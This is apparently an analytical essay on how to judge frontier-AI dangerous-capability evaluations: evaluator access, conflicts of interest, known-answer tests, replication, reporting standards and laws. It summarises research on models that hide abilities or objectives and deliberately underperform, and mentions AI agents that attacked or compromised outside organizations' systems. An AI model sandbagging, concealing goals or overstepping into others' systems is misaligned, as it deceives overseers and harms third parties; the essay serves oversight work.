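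SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra (15 weekdays from first access to final report), but it had only one working week to test the version closest to release, the updated launch-candidate configurations that OpenAI supplied on November 6. OpenAI released the model four days after receiving the final report. The preliminary findings were probably more useful than the final ones, because SecureBio delivered them on October 30, early enough for OpenAI to fix the refusal problem they described.

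A reader should therefore check how long the test lasted, when evaluators received the version that matters, and when the developer received their findings. Four days may be enough to run a finished set of multiple-choice questions, but it is very little for agentic tasks, which take several rounds of elicitation. If evaluators reduce the scope of a short test, the developer shouldn't cite it for more than it covered.

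### What access allows

Evaluators often complain about limited access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outsiders often get limited access to the model and information about it, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, even well-known evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have limited access.

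In September 2026 several developers promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint just before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Its example is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, an attack that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

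Even full access would not show how good an evaluation was. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published soon after the companies made their commitments, raises the problem of making sure the results are useful. Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests illustrate the difference between access and evidence, because the company had the transcripts for months before anyone searched them.

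Access limits what evaluators could have found, but a reader also needs to know how they used it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. Such a report is easier to judge than a promise of employee-like access because a reader can compare each claim with the evidence the evaluators examined. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. With a regular schedule, outsiders will notice if the reports stop.

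### What they stood to lose

A developer's own evaluators work for a company that wants to release its model. Outside evaluators usually need that company's cooperation for their next evaluation. METR disclosed that it had an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers because it worked with nonpublic models and used AI products without paying for all the computation. It says it otherwise takes no payment from these companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research center with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

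Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator rely on a single funder. Either reform would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator financially, but the company could still refuse to let the evaluator test its next model.

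The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes the AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under the standard, the developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as someone on the evaluation also working for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluators METR, SecureBio and Transluce are early adopters.

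A public letter sets out broader terms for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories and lists five conditions:

- Evaluators keep editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
- Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
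- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited, temporary redactions.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may not meet the condition on other business, because the consulting firm also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR found no acknowledgment of the potential conflict in either company's press release.

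In the strongest published criticism of AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are weaker than those of ordinary scientific journals. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluating organization and the developer at the same time, so it misses someone who has just left the developer, recently consulted for it or is considering a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which METR answered "No" to the employment question although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

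The rule against control by the developer also doesn't cover control by its competitors. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence about whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also criticizes how AEF-1 treats family ties, donors with stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access.

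After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and his second post replies to it. The Forum's September letter answers part of his case, because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, including competitors. It also calls for protection from retaliation, but it has no rule on recent employment. AEF-1 doesn't ask specifically about job offers, though its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover them. Bak-Coleman took the METR case from METR's own disclosure section, so the information was available to readers despite the "No". A disclosure made under AEF-1 also revealed that SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra.

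The employment question should still be broader. Asking about the past four years and any pending offers would add one line, and evaluators who now volunteer this information wouldn't have to decide for themselves what is relevant.

Banning everyone with a past connection would be harder to justify. Robin Bloomfield, whose consultancy assesses the safety of critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise that American heart associations use for their medical guidelines, in which a panelist with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a former employee help with the scaffold but not decide whether the model is below the threshold.

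A conflict of interest should lower a reader's confidence mainly in findings that suit the interested party. If an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer reports that the developer's model is dangerous, the conflict makes the report more credible. If a competitor has invested in the evaluator, the bias could instead be against the developer.

### Credentials and performance

Even complete answers about the evaluators' background, time and conflicts of interest are indirect evidence of rigor, because they show how well the evaluators might be expected to do rather than how well they did. In a made-up example, suppose 90% of careful teams and 70% of careless teams include someone with a relevant doctorate. A reader who initially thinks a team is 50% likely to be careful should raise that to only 56% after learning that it includes someone with such a doctorate.

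Now suppose that someone gives the team three models, each with an ability that only the person who set the test knows about, and the team finds all three. If careful teams find such an ability 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, the chances of finding all three are

0.9³ ≈ 73% for a careful team, and 0.3³ ≈ 2.7% for a careless one.

The likelihood ratio is 27, which raises the reader's belief from 50% to about 96%. Even a very small performance test can be far more informative than a credential.

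In a known-answer test, whoever sets the test knows the model's true ability and can compare it with what the evaluators report. The test can measure how much of that ability the evaluators draw out. If the model's true score is 60% and they get it to 48%, they fall short by one-fifth. If they fell short by the same fraction on a model whose true ability is unknown, and it scored 17%, its true score would be about 21%, which could put it above a threshold of 20%. The test can also measure whether the evaluators can tell a model with a hidden ability from one without.

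For the second kind of measurement, some of the models must have nothing hidden. Evaluators who reported a hidden ability in every model would find every real one, but their verdicts would be useless for distinguishing the models. The earlier drop in the probability of a hidden ability from 30% to 4%, with a 90% detection rate, assumed no false alarms. If the evaluators raise false alarms on half of all clean models, a clean verdict lowers the probability only to 8%. If they raise them on 90%, the probability stays at 30%.

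### What known-answer tests have found

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential version of the known-answer test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their models performed well only when the prompt included a password, so the researchers could measure full ability with the password and then see how much they could recover without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered all of it. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning (training by reward) often worked too. Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could become a problem when a model is more capable than the people writing them.

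The experiments tested techniques more than evaluators, because the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. The experiments also measured how much ability the techniques recovered, so they gave no false-alarm rate.

In an auditing game, one team prepares models and another investigates them without knowing the answer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model that Anthropic researchers had trained. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. This supports giving evaluators deep access, though one failed team is weak evidence. The game tested whether teams could find an objective rather than an ability, and it provides no false-alarm rate because the teams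 investigated no model without a hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by UK AISI and its collaborators, that was closer to a capability evaluation. Investigators examined several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and could not reliably tell these from the ordinary ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of the models that had been holding back. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so investigators who treated any improvement as a sign of deliberate underperformance would have raised false alarms.

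For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the successful recovery matters more than the failed detection, because evaluators who can get the model to its full score don't need to know whether it was holding back. The recovery doesn't support a developer's argument that a model isn't hiding anything if that argument relies only on the model's behavior without further training.

### How much a good result proves

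A useful record of a known-answer test gives the number of models with and without a planted ability, the evaluators' successes and false alarms, and who prepared the models. It should also show that the evaluators worked under the same conditions as in the real evaluation. A team that found a planted ability in six weeks with full access to the weights has not shown that it could do so in four days without them. The result also becomes less relevant if the people who took the test leave the team.

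The number of models matters because evaluators with a mediocre detection rate can still get a perfect record on a short test. After three successes out of three, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only 37%. That result is enough to distinguish the careful team from the careless one in the earlier example, but not to establish the careful team's 90% rate. Ten out of ten gives a lower bound of 74%, and nine out of ten gives 61%. To support a claim of 90% detection, evaluators would need 29 successes in a row.

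Even then, the 90% applies only to planted abilities. Testers can plant only abilities they know how to hide and restore. Eliciting a natural ability might require a technique that nobody has discovered yet, and a model that learned to hold back during its ordinary training might be harder to correct than one that researchers trained to do so over a few days. Fine-tuning may work so well on planted abilities because researchers usually hide them with fine-tuning too.

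Failing a known-answer test is more informative than passing one. Evaluators who can't find an ability known to be recoverable should not claim that a different model lacks one. If they do find planted abilities, their detection rate for natural ones is still uncertain. Suppose a team detects 90% of planted abilities, and a reader thinks its rate for natural ones is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, which averages to 60%. If the reader initially thought there was a 30% chance that a model had a particular natural ability, the team's failure to find it would lower that estimate to about 15%. The estimate would fall to about 4% if the reader were sure that the 90% rate also applied to natural abilities.

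### Having another team repeat the evaluation

A second team can test the first team's work on the real model, where nobody has planted the answer. The problems it can find depend on which part of the work it repeats. Running the same code again catches random variation and reporting mistakes, while regrading the same transcripts catches scoring errors. To find out whether the first team elicited the model's capabilities well, the second team has to build its own prompts and scaffold without being limited to the first team's choices. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, draws a similar distinction between confirming a developer's results and adding independent methods.

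*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run each test in the developer's setup and in a standard one, then publish both scores. The auditor would need a checkpoint very similar to the released model, and the paper acknowledges that this similarity is hard to verify.

When two teams fail to find an ability, their results are much more reassuring than one team's only if the teams could have failed for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having an ability, and each team has a 70% chance of detecting it if it exists. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 11%. A second failure lowers it to about 4% if the teams' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 11% if one team always misses the ability when the other does. Teams that share a scaffold, take the same advice from the developer or work in the same broken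 environment are closer to the second case.

The overlap between two teams' successes gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

tasks the model can do ≈ (solved with team A × solved with team B) ÷ solved with both.

Suppose the model solves 12 tasks with team A and 10 with team B. If 8 are the same, the estimated number of tasks it can solve is 15. The teams found 14 between them, so they probably missed about one. If only 3 are the same, the estimate is 40, and the 19 they found are fewer than half. The method assumes all the tasks are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low, so a reader should treat it as a minimum.

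Few outsiders can repeat a pre-release evaluation. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that research models had compromised other organizations' systems. But nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

### Comparing the findings with what outsiders achieve later

Many more people can test a model after its release. If they soon get much more out of it than the evaluators did, the evaluators probably missed something. This check works like a known-answer test on a natural ability, except that the answer comes only after release. For example, SecureBio later tested o3 and found a gain in virology troubleshooting that OpenAI's report had not shown.

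The comparison comes too late to affect the release, but it can build a track record. Suppose the best public scores within six months of a developer's last five releases were higher than its own by 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 percentage points. If its next model scores 25% against a threshold of 40%, adding the largest of those gaps gives 39%, which is just below. A score of 30% would become 44%, and the developer would need better evidence before claiming the model is safely below the threshold. Five releases are too few to show that a larger gap won't occur, so a cautious developer would allow for a gap of more than 14 points.

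Later users may also have better tools than any evaluator had before release. A fair comparison should distinguish later scores achieved with methods that existed before release from those that depend on newer methods. If users outscore the evaluators with methods that already existed, that suggests the evaluators were careless or rushed. Gaps caused by newer methods are nobody's fault, but the developer still has to plan for them if the model remains in use.

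Comparing the evaluators' score with outsiders' scores is least reliable for the most dangerous abilities. Public users face safeguards that the evaluators could switch off, and someone who gets real help with a weapon is unlikely to publish the result. Harmless tests of related skills, such as general laboratory troubleshooting, are a better basis for comparison. If no outsider beats the evaluators' score, a reader should also check how many people tried. When nobody else has run a specialized test, the evaluators' score will be unbeaten even if their elicitation was weak.

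## What published reports disclose and what standards and laws require

Until a model is released, most outsiders can judge its evaluation only from the developer's written reports. Researchers have proposed a standard for these reports and graded some system cards against it. European and American rules now require some of this documentation.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

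| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the methods used |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error, the number of runs, scores under other conditions |
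| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release |

For each criterion, a reviewer gives a report 0.5 points for meeting the minimum requirement, 1 point for also meeting the further requirements, and 0 otherwise. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original benchmark paper.

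The criterion on elicitation methods covers what evaluators did "to surface the full range of model capabilities". For half a point, the report must list the methods used in each evaluation, including:

- how the evaluators prompted the model
- how they sampled its answers, for example with best-of-N
- whether they gave it tools or a scaffold (for tests of agents, the report must also describe the tools, the scaffold and the test environment)
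- any fine-tuning they did for the evaluation.

For a full point, the report must describe these methods in great detail. It must describe the fine-tuning data, explain how the evaluators designed their prompts, and include example prompts if possible. It must also state the limits on resources such as time or tokens, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

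The same group has one criterion for the model version and another for safeguards. A developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how far that version's abilities differ from the released model's. Under the safeguards criterion, a developer must state which safeguards were on and whether the evaluators tried to get past them. Full credit requires explaining how hard they tried, or why they didn't try.

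STREAM would expose many weak evaluations, but a report could meet its elicitation criteria without stating how many attempts ran out of tokens or how long the staff spent improving their scaffold. The standard calls for reporting the qualifications of the people who graded the answers, but not of the people who did the elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues do include staff time in their sample text, in which an invented developer reports that six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks.

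McCaslin and colleagues emphasize that STREAM is a standard for grading reports, not evaluations, and warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe. A report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws.

In the sample text for the elicitation criterion, an invented developer allows 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per response. Stating those limits earns credit even though the token limit is only about a quarter of the budget that UK AISI researchers found too small for Humanity's Last Exam. The disclosure is still useful because a reader who sees the low limit knows to ask for a test with a higher one.

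A report can also score high while omitting the information that matters most. At most 23 criteria normally apply to one evaluation, because some are alternatives (for example, one set covers human graders and another covers automatic ones). A report that left out the model version, the safeguards and the elicitation methods could still score 20 out of 23, or 87%. A reader checking a rule-out claim should therefore look at the elicitation criteria separately.

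To meet the criterion on alternative test conditions, a report must give scores under other conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or explain why there are none. In one invented example, a model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation and 63.7% with a better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. In another example, a developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If both examples described the same test, the standard score alone would support ruling out the ability, and the higher score would overturn that conclusion.

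### How three system cards compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of the researchers behind STREAM graded the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most benchmarks, two researchers graded the card independently. The group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. The companies had published all three cards before STREAM existed, so the grades show what developers disclosed by choice.

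The researchers found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by some card for some benchmark, and that 8 of those were fully met. The reporting on any single benchmark met fewer criteria. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The highest counts for any benchmark were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

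No card met any of the other seven criteria. One of these covered elicitation methods, so no card fully described how the evaluators had drawn out the model's ability on any benchmark. By the paper's count, no card earned even the half point for this criterion. A card that scored zero may still have disclosed some of its methods, because the half point requires every item on the minimum list. For example, a card that described its prompts and tools but not its sampling method would get zero.

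None of the cards gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Without such conditions, a developer that says it weighed several tests together can keep the same conclusion after almost any set of scores. If it had written beforehand that a score above 60% would trigger further testing, outsiders could check whether it did that testing. STREAM's criteria therefore also cover whether the developer registered its conditions before running the tests.

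The cards also lacked example questions. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, or how detailed a correct answer had to be. A score is hard to interpret without that information, even if the elicitation was excellent.

Each company could easily have fixed some omissions by following a competitor's example. All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark whose easier format did not show o3's progress. Google was the only one to give labeled confidence intervals for it and the only one to omit human scores.

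### Missing settings in benchmark results generally

*Evaluation Cards* includes an audit of about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The audit covers benchmarks in general, including many tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about reports on dangerous capabilities.

The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether the record for each included a few basic settings needed to repeat the test. These were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens and, for tests of agents, also the harness, evaluation plan and limits. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6%, and the evaluation plan and limits were missing for every test of agents.

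Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, the outside parties' records included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the developers' records.

The audit's result of exactly zero may be too low. Its structured database draws on evaluation software, leaderboards and community contributions, so it could easily have missed a token limit that a developer gave only in the text of a system card. McFadyen and colleagues found a token limit in almost a third of their sources, which included system cards. They looked at different benchmarks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but developers' own documents may disclose somewhat more than the audit suggests. Even so, most readers would not know how much computation the model had.

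When nearly all evaluators leave a setting out of their reports, readers can learn little about any one evaluator from the omission. A widely used reporting standard makes the omission more informative, which helps readers interpret even the reports that don't follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 94% of careful evaluators and 97% of careless ones leave out the token limit. A reader who is 50% confident that an evaluation was careful should lower that confidence only to 49% after seeing that the report omits the limit. If a standard reduced those shares to 10% and 50%, the same omission should lower the reader's confidence to 17%.

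Missing settings also make it harder to explain why evaluators disagree. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Several organizations had reported on the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't allow for sampling error. Without the settings, a reader can't separate chance from differences in elicitation.

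### What companies disclosed about elicitation in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence on dangerous-capability evaluations. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 index covers what nine companies had disclosed by June 3, including the elicitation methods they reported for one leading model each:

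| Company and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds with tools, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Repeated attempts, scaffolds with tools, versions with fewer refusals, open-ended probing by outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extended reasoning; scaffolds, tools and multi-turn prompting appear only in a report on an earlier model |
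| Meta, Muse Spark | Repeated attempts, scaffolds with tools, summaries of long histories, helpful-only versions |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None |

Four of the nine companies mentioned no elicitation methods. Some of the others gave numbers that let a reader compare the test with what a persistent attacker could do. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Meta reported success rates for up to 30 attempts, and the model could submit up to 100 answers per challenge. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of its own hacking challenges and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

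An entry in the table shows that a company used a technique for at least some of its evaluations, but not how well.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for more details of the evaluations. Under STREAM, details that appear only in the older report would earn no credit. A reader should check whether Google adjusted the older scaffold for the newer model, since the best setup for one model can be a poor choice for another.

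Companies were clearer about which version they had tested. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Google changed its model afterwards but described the changes.

Developers also made some progress on stating what a result would mean. According to the index, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with numerical thresholds it had set in advance for the biology tests most relevant to the Critical level. Anthropic based its conclusion about AI research ability partly on measured trends and partly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. That method may be sound, but outsiders can't repeat it, which makes the conclusion harder to check.

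No company scored above C+ in the index's risk assessment category, which also covers outside testing and trials with human participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C+, Meta got D+, xAI got D-, and the other four failed. Reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. The institute could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful, a weakness of any assessment based on public documents. A company that described its work poorly could also get a lower grade than one that did less but described it well.

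### What laws ask developers to write down

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission notes that only a few companies fall into this group. A Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as voluntary in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* website. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that companies may show compliance in other ways.

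In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The table compares their reporting duties with those in the Code, using the Future of Life Institute's summary for the state laws:

| Rule | What the developer must report | Quality or occurrence? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | How it identified, analyzed and reduced systemic risks | Quality: the Code sets standards for the testing | The EU's AI Office |
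| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its safety framework | Mainly occurrence | Readers of the developer's transparency report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same summaries; the law also requires independent audits | Mainly occurrence, unless the auditors examine quality | Readers of the transparency report, plus the auditors |

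Of these, only the Code sets an explicit standard for elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the abilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use. Evaluations must also be reproducible and valid, both within the test and as evidence about the real world. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

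The "state of the art" standard changes as methods improve, which suits a field where a token budget can become too small within a year. But companies and regulators may disagree about which methods qualify. A company could defend its choice of methods by comparing its score with the score obtained by a public scaffold or a second team.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows an exception to the state-of-the-art standard if a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. As in Stein-Perlman's argument for light evaluations, a near-zero score on a much easier version of the test might qualify, but a score just below the threshold, obtained with basic prompting, should not.

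Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This report may contain more than the public system card, so an outsider who finds no elicitation details in the card can't conclude that the developer never wrote them down. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to request information and access to models, and to order recalls. It can therefore ask for transcripts or run its own tests if a report seems to lack detail.

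The American laws are less demanding about what a report must contain. They require a developer to produce a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The required items listed in the Future of Life Institute's summary don't include prompts, scaffolds, token limits or evaluators' qualifications. A developer could probably cover the required items in a few paragraphs without showing how hard it had tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

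Any standard of quality for the American reports comes mainly from the developer's own safety framework, because the law requires summaries of assessments carried out under that framework. A reader should therefore start with the framework. If the developer promised there to match the elicitation a well-funded criminal group could do, the transparency report should show how it met that promise. Almost any test would satisfy a promise of only "appropriate testing".

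Illinois's audits could add what the written summaries lack, depending on what the auditors check. An auditor who only compares the developer's actions with its framework can confirm that the promised tests took place. To judge the quality of those tests, the auditor would need to read failed attempts, check the test settings, and perhaps ask another team to try to beat the score. The index's expert panel warned that the new laws will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously.

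A draft standard from Shanghai calls for evaluation reports to document their methods in detail and analyze false positives and false negatives. If "false negatives" includes dangerous abilities that a test missed, evaluators would need something like a known-answer test to estimate how often that happens. The draft is only a recommended standard, though, and its section on testing dangerous capabilities concentrates on cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI.

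### The case for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. McCaslin and colleagues say reports should omit detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, critical steps in an attack, and details about specific pathogens that aren't widely known. They also let developers withhold techniques that could help attackers bypass safeguards. Elicitation records are especially sensitive because attackers could use a complete account of how evaluators got the most dangerous answers to get those answers themselves.

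Elicitation methods can be trade secrets too. A scaffold that helps a model find security flaws may also make it better at ordinary programming, and a developer that has spent months building one has little reason to give it to competitors.

Publishing the questions can ruin a test. If they end up in the training data of later models, those models may score well by remembering the answers. The developer would then have to write new questions, which is expensive when writing them requires specialists in virology or chemistry.

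Evaluation teams often work to tight commercial deadlines, and more reporting could take time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this burden by asking mainly for information that a rigorous evaluation would already have produced. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

These arguments justify withholding some questions, prompts and code, but not most of what a reader needs. A developer can safely publish the model version, the number of questions and attempts, the token limit, the share of attempts that reached it, the number of refusals, and the hours its staff spent on elicitation. None of this would help someone make a weapon or reconstruct the test. The case for secrecy is weaker still when a competitor already publishes the same kind of detail, as Meta does with its number of attempts.

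Developers can publish parts of a hazardous question. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the question asks for a protocol to make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer removes the pathogen's name, the genetic target and the laboratory steps. A reader can still see what kind of task it is, which equipment the model should assume, and roughly how long each missing part of the answer is. The developer also says the question is about average in difficulty for the test. OpenAI has published redacted questions of this kind.

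Publishing one example does little harm to a private test. If Anthropic released one of its 33 questions on biological weapons and a later model memorized the answer, the model's score would rise by at most 3 percentage points, unless the example also helped it with other questions. Anthropic could avoid this increase by dropping the published question from later tests.

A developer can publish the effect of a secret scaffold or a dangerous prompt without publishing the method. It could report, for example, that a private scaffold raised the score from 47% to 53% and that a larger budget with repeated attempts raised it to 64%. Readers would learn how much the result depends on elicitation and whether the gains were still large when the evaluators stopped. The developer can also show the method to an independent party, which can publish a statement about what it saw.

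## Whether the traces can be trusted

A developer could publish every record an outsider asks for and still mislead. It could keep only the runs that suit it, invent or edit records, or fill in the required sections without doing the work they describe. Each of these problems has a partial remedy.

### Keeping only the favorable runs

Evaluation teams run many tests they never publish, usually for innocent reasons such as debugging a scaffold. The record becomes misleading when scores influence which runs the developer keeps. A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks an ability benefits from keeping the runs with low scores.

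Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 22% of attempts and the developer's danger threshold is 20%. In a run of 100 independent attempts, the model has about a 28% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer does five such runs and publishes only the lowest score, the chance that the published score is below the threshold is about 80%. The published log would be genuine, and a reader who checked every transcript in it would find nothing wrong.

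A developer can also drop whole tests, or choose the threshold after seeing the score. Advance registration makes this harder. Before testing, the developer writes down the tests, the number of runs and the threshold, and gives the dated document to someone outside the company. METR (2025), in a note to its review of an OpenAI evaluation, says developers should ideally publish thresholds and keep them the same across models, though new benchmarks make that difficult. As a compromise, it suggests updating the thresholds regularly and sharing them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

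A developer that wants to keep its thresholds secret could publish a hash of the document that states them, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When the developer later releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This works only if the developer publishes a single hash for each evaluation, because otherwise it could register several thresholds and reveal the convenient one.

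Registration can't reveal tests that the developer ran privately beforehand, and a registered test can still be weak. Registering too much could harm elicitation, because good evaluators change their prompts after reading failed attempts. It is better to set the threshold and the final test tasks in advance and record changes to the prompts as they happen.

### Invented or edited records

Whoever holds a run log can usually edit it. One safeguard is for a reviewer to compare a complete inventory of runs, including crashed and abandoned ones, with computing records kept by someone outside the evaluation team, such as a cloud provider's bills or the usage records of the developer's own data center.

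Suppose the inventory lists 400 runs that used 6 billion tokens, while the computing records for the same project show 9 billion. The developer has to explain the other 3 billion. It may have used them for debugging or for runs it left out of the inventory. An invented run would produce the opposite discrepancy, because the inventory would include tokens that the computing records don't show. An inventory would also help honest developers. With one, Anthropic might have noticed sooner that its first search of old cybersecurity transcripts had missed a set.

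Small omissions are hard to catch this way. An attempt that used 50 million tokens would be less than 1% of the 9 billion, and a reviewer would probably attribute a gap that small to rounding or debugging. A developer that runs its own data centers also controls both sets of records. And the totals could match even if someone changed the scores afterwards. To guard against that, the developer could give an outside party a hash of each log as soon as the run ends.

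### Traces produced as a formality

Some traces become less informative once a standard requires them. In the first section's example, an account of attempts rerun after a tool broke raised a reader's estimate of the chance that the evaluators were careful. The estimate rose from 50% to 86% because few careless teams wrote such an account. If a standard required the account, and 95% of careful teams and 55% of careless ones then wrote one, it would raise the estimate to only 63%. A missing account would become stronger evidence of carelessness, so the requirement could still be worthwhile.

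A reviewer can test whether the team's checks were more than a formality by choosing runs at random after the report is finished and asking for the evidence on each: the transcript, the changes to the prompt, and the notes of whoever read the failure. If the team skipped the checks on 20% of its runs, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of those runs. If it skipped them on 5%, the chance is only 40%.

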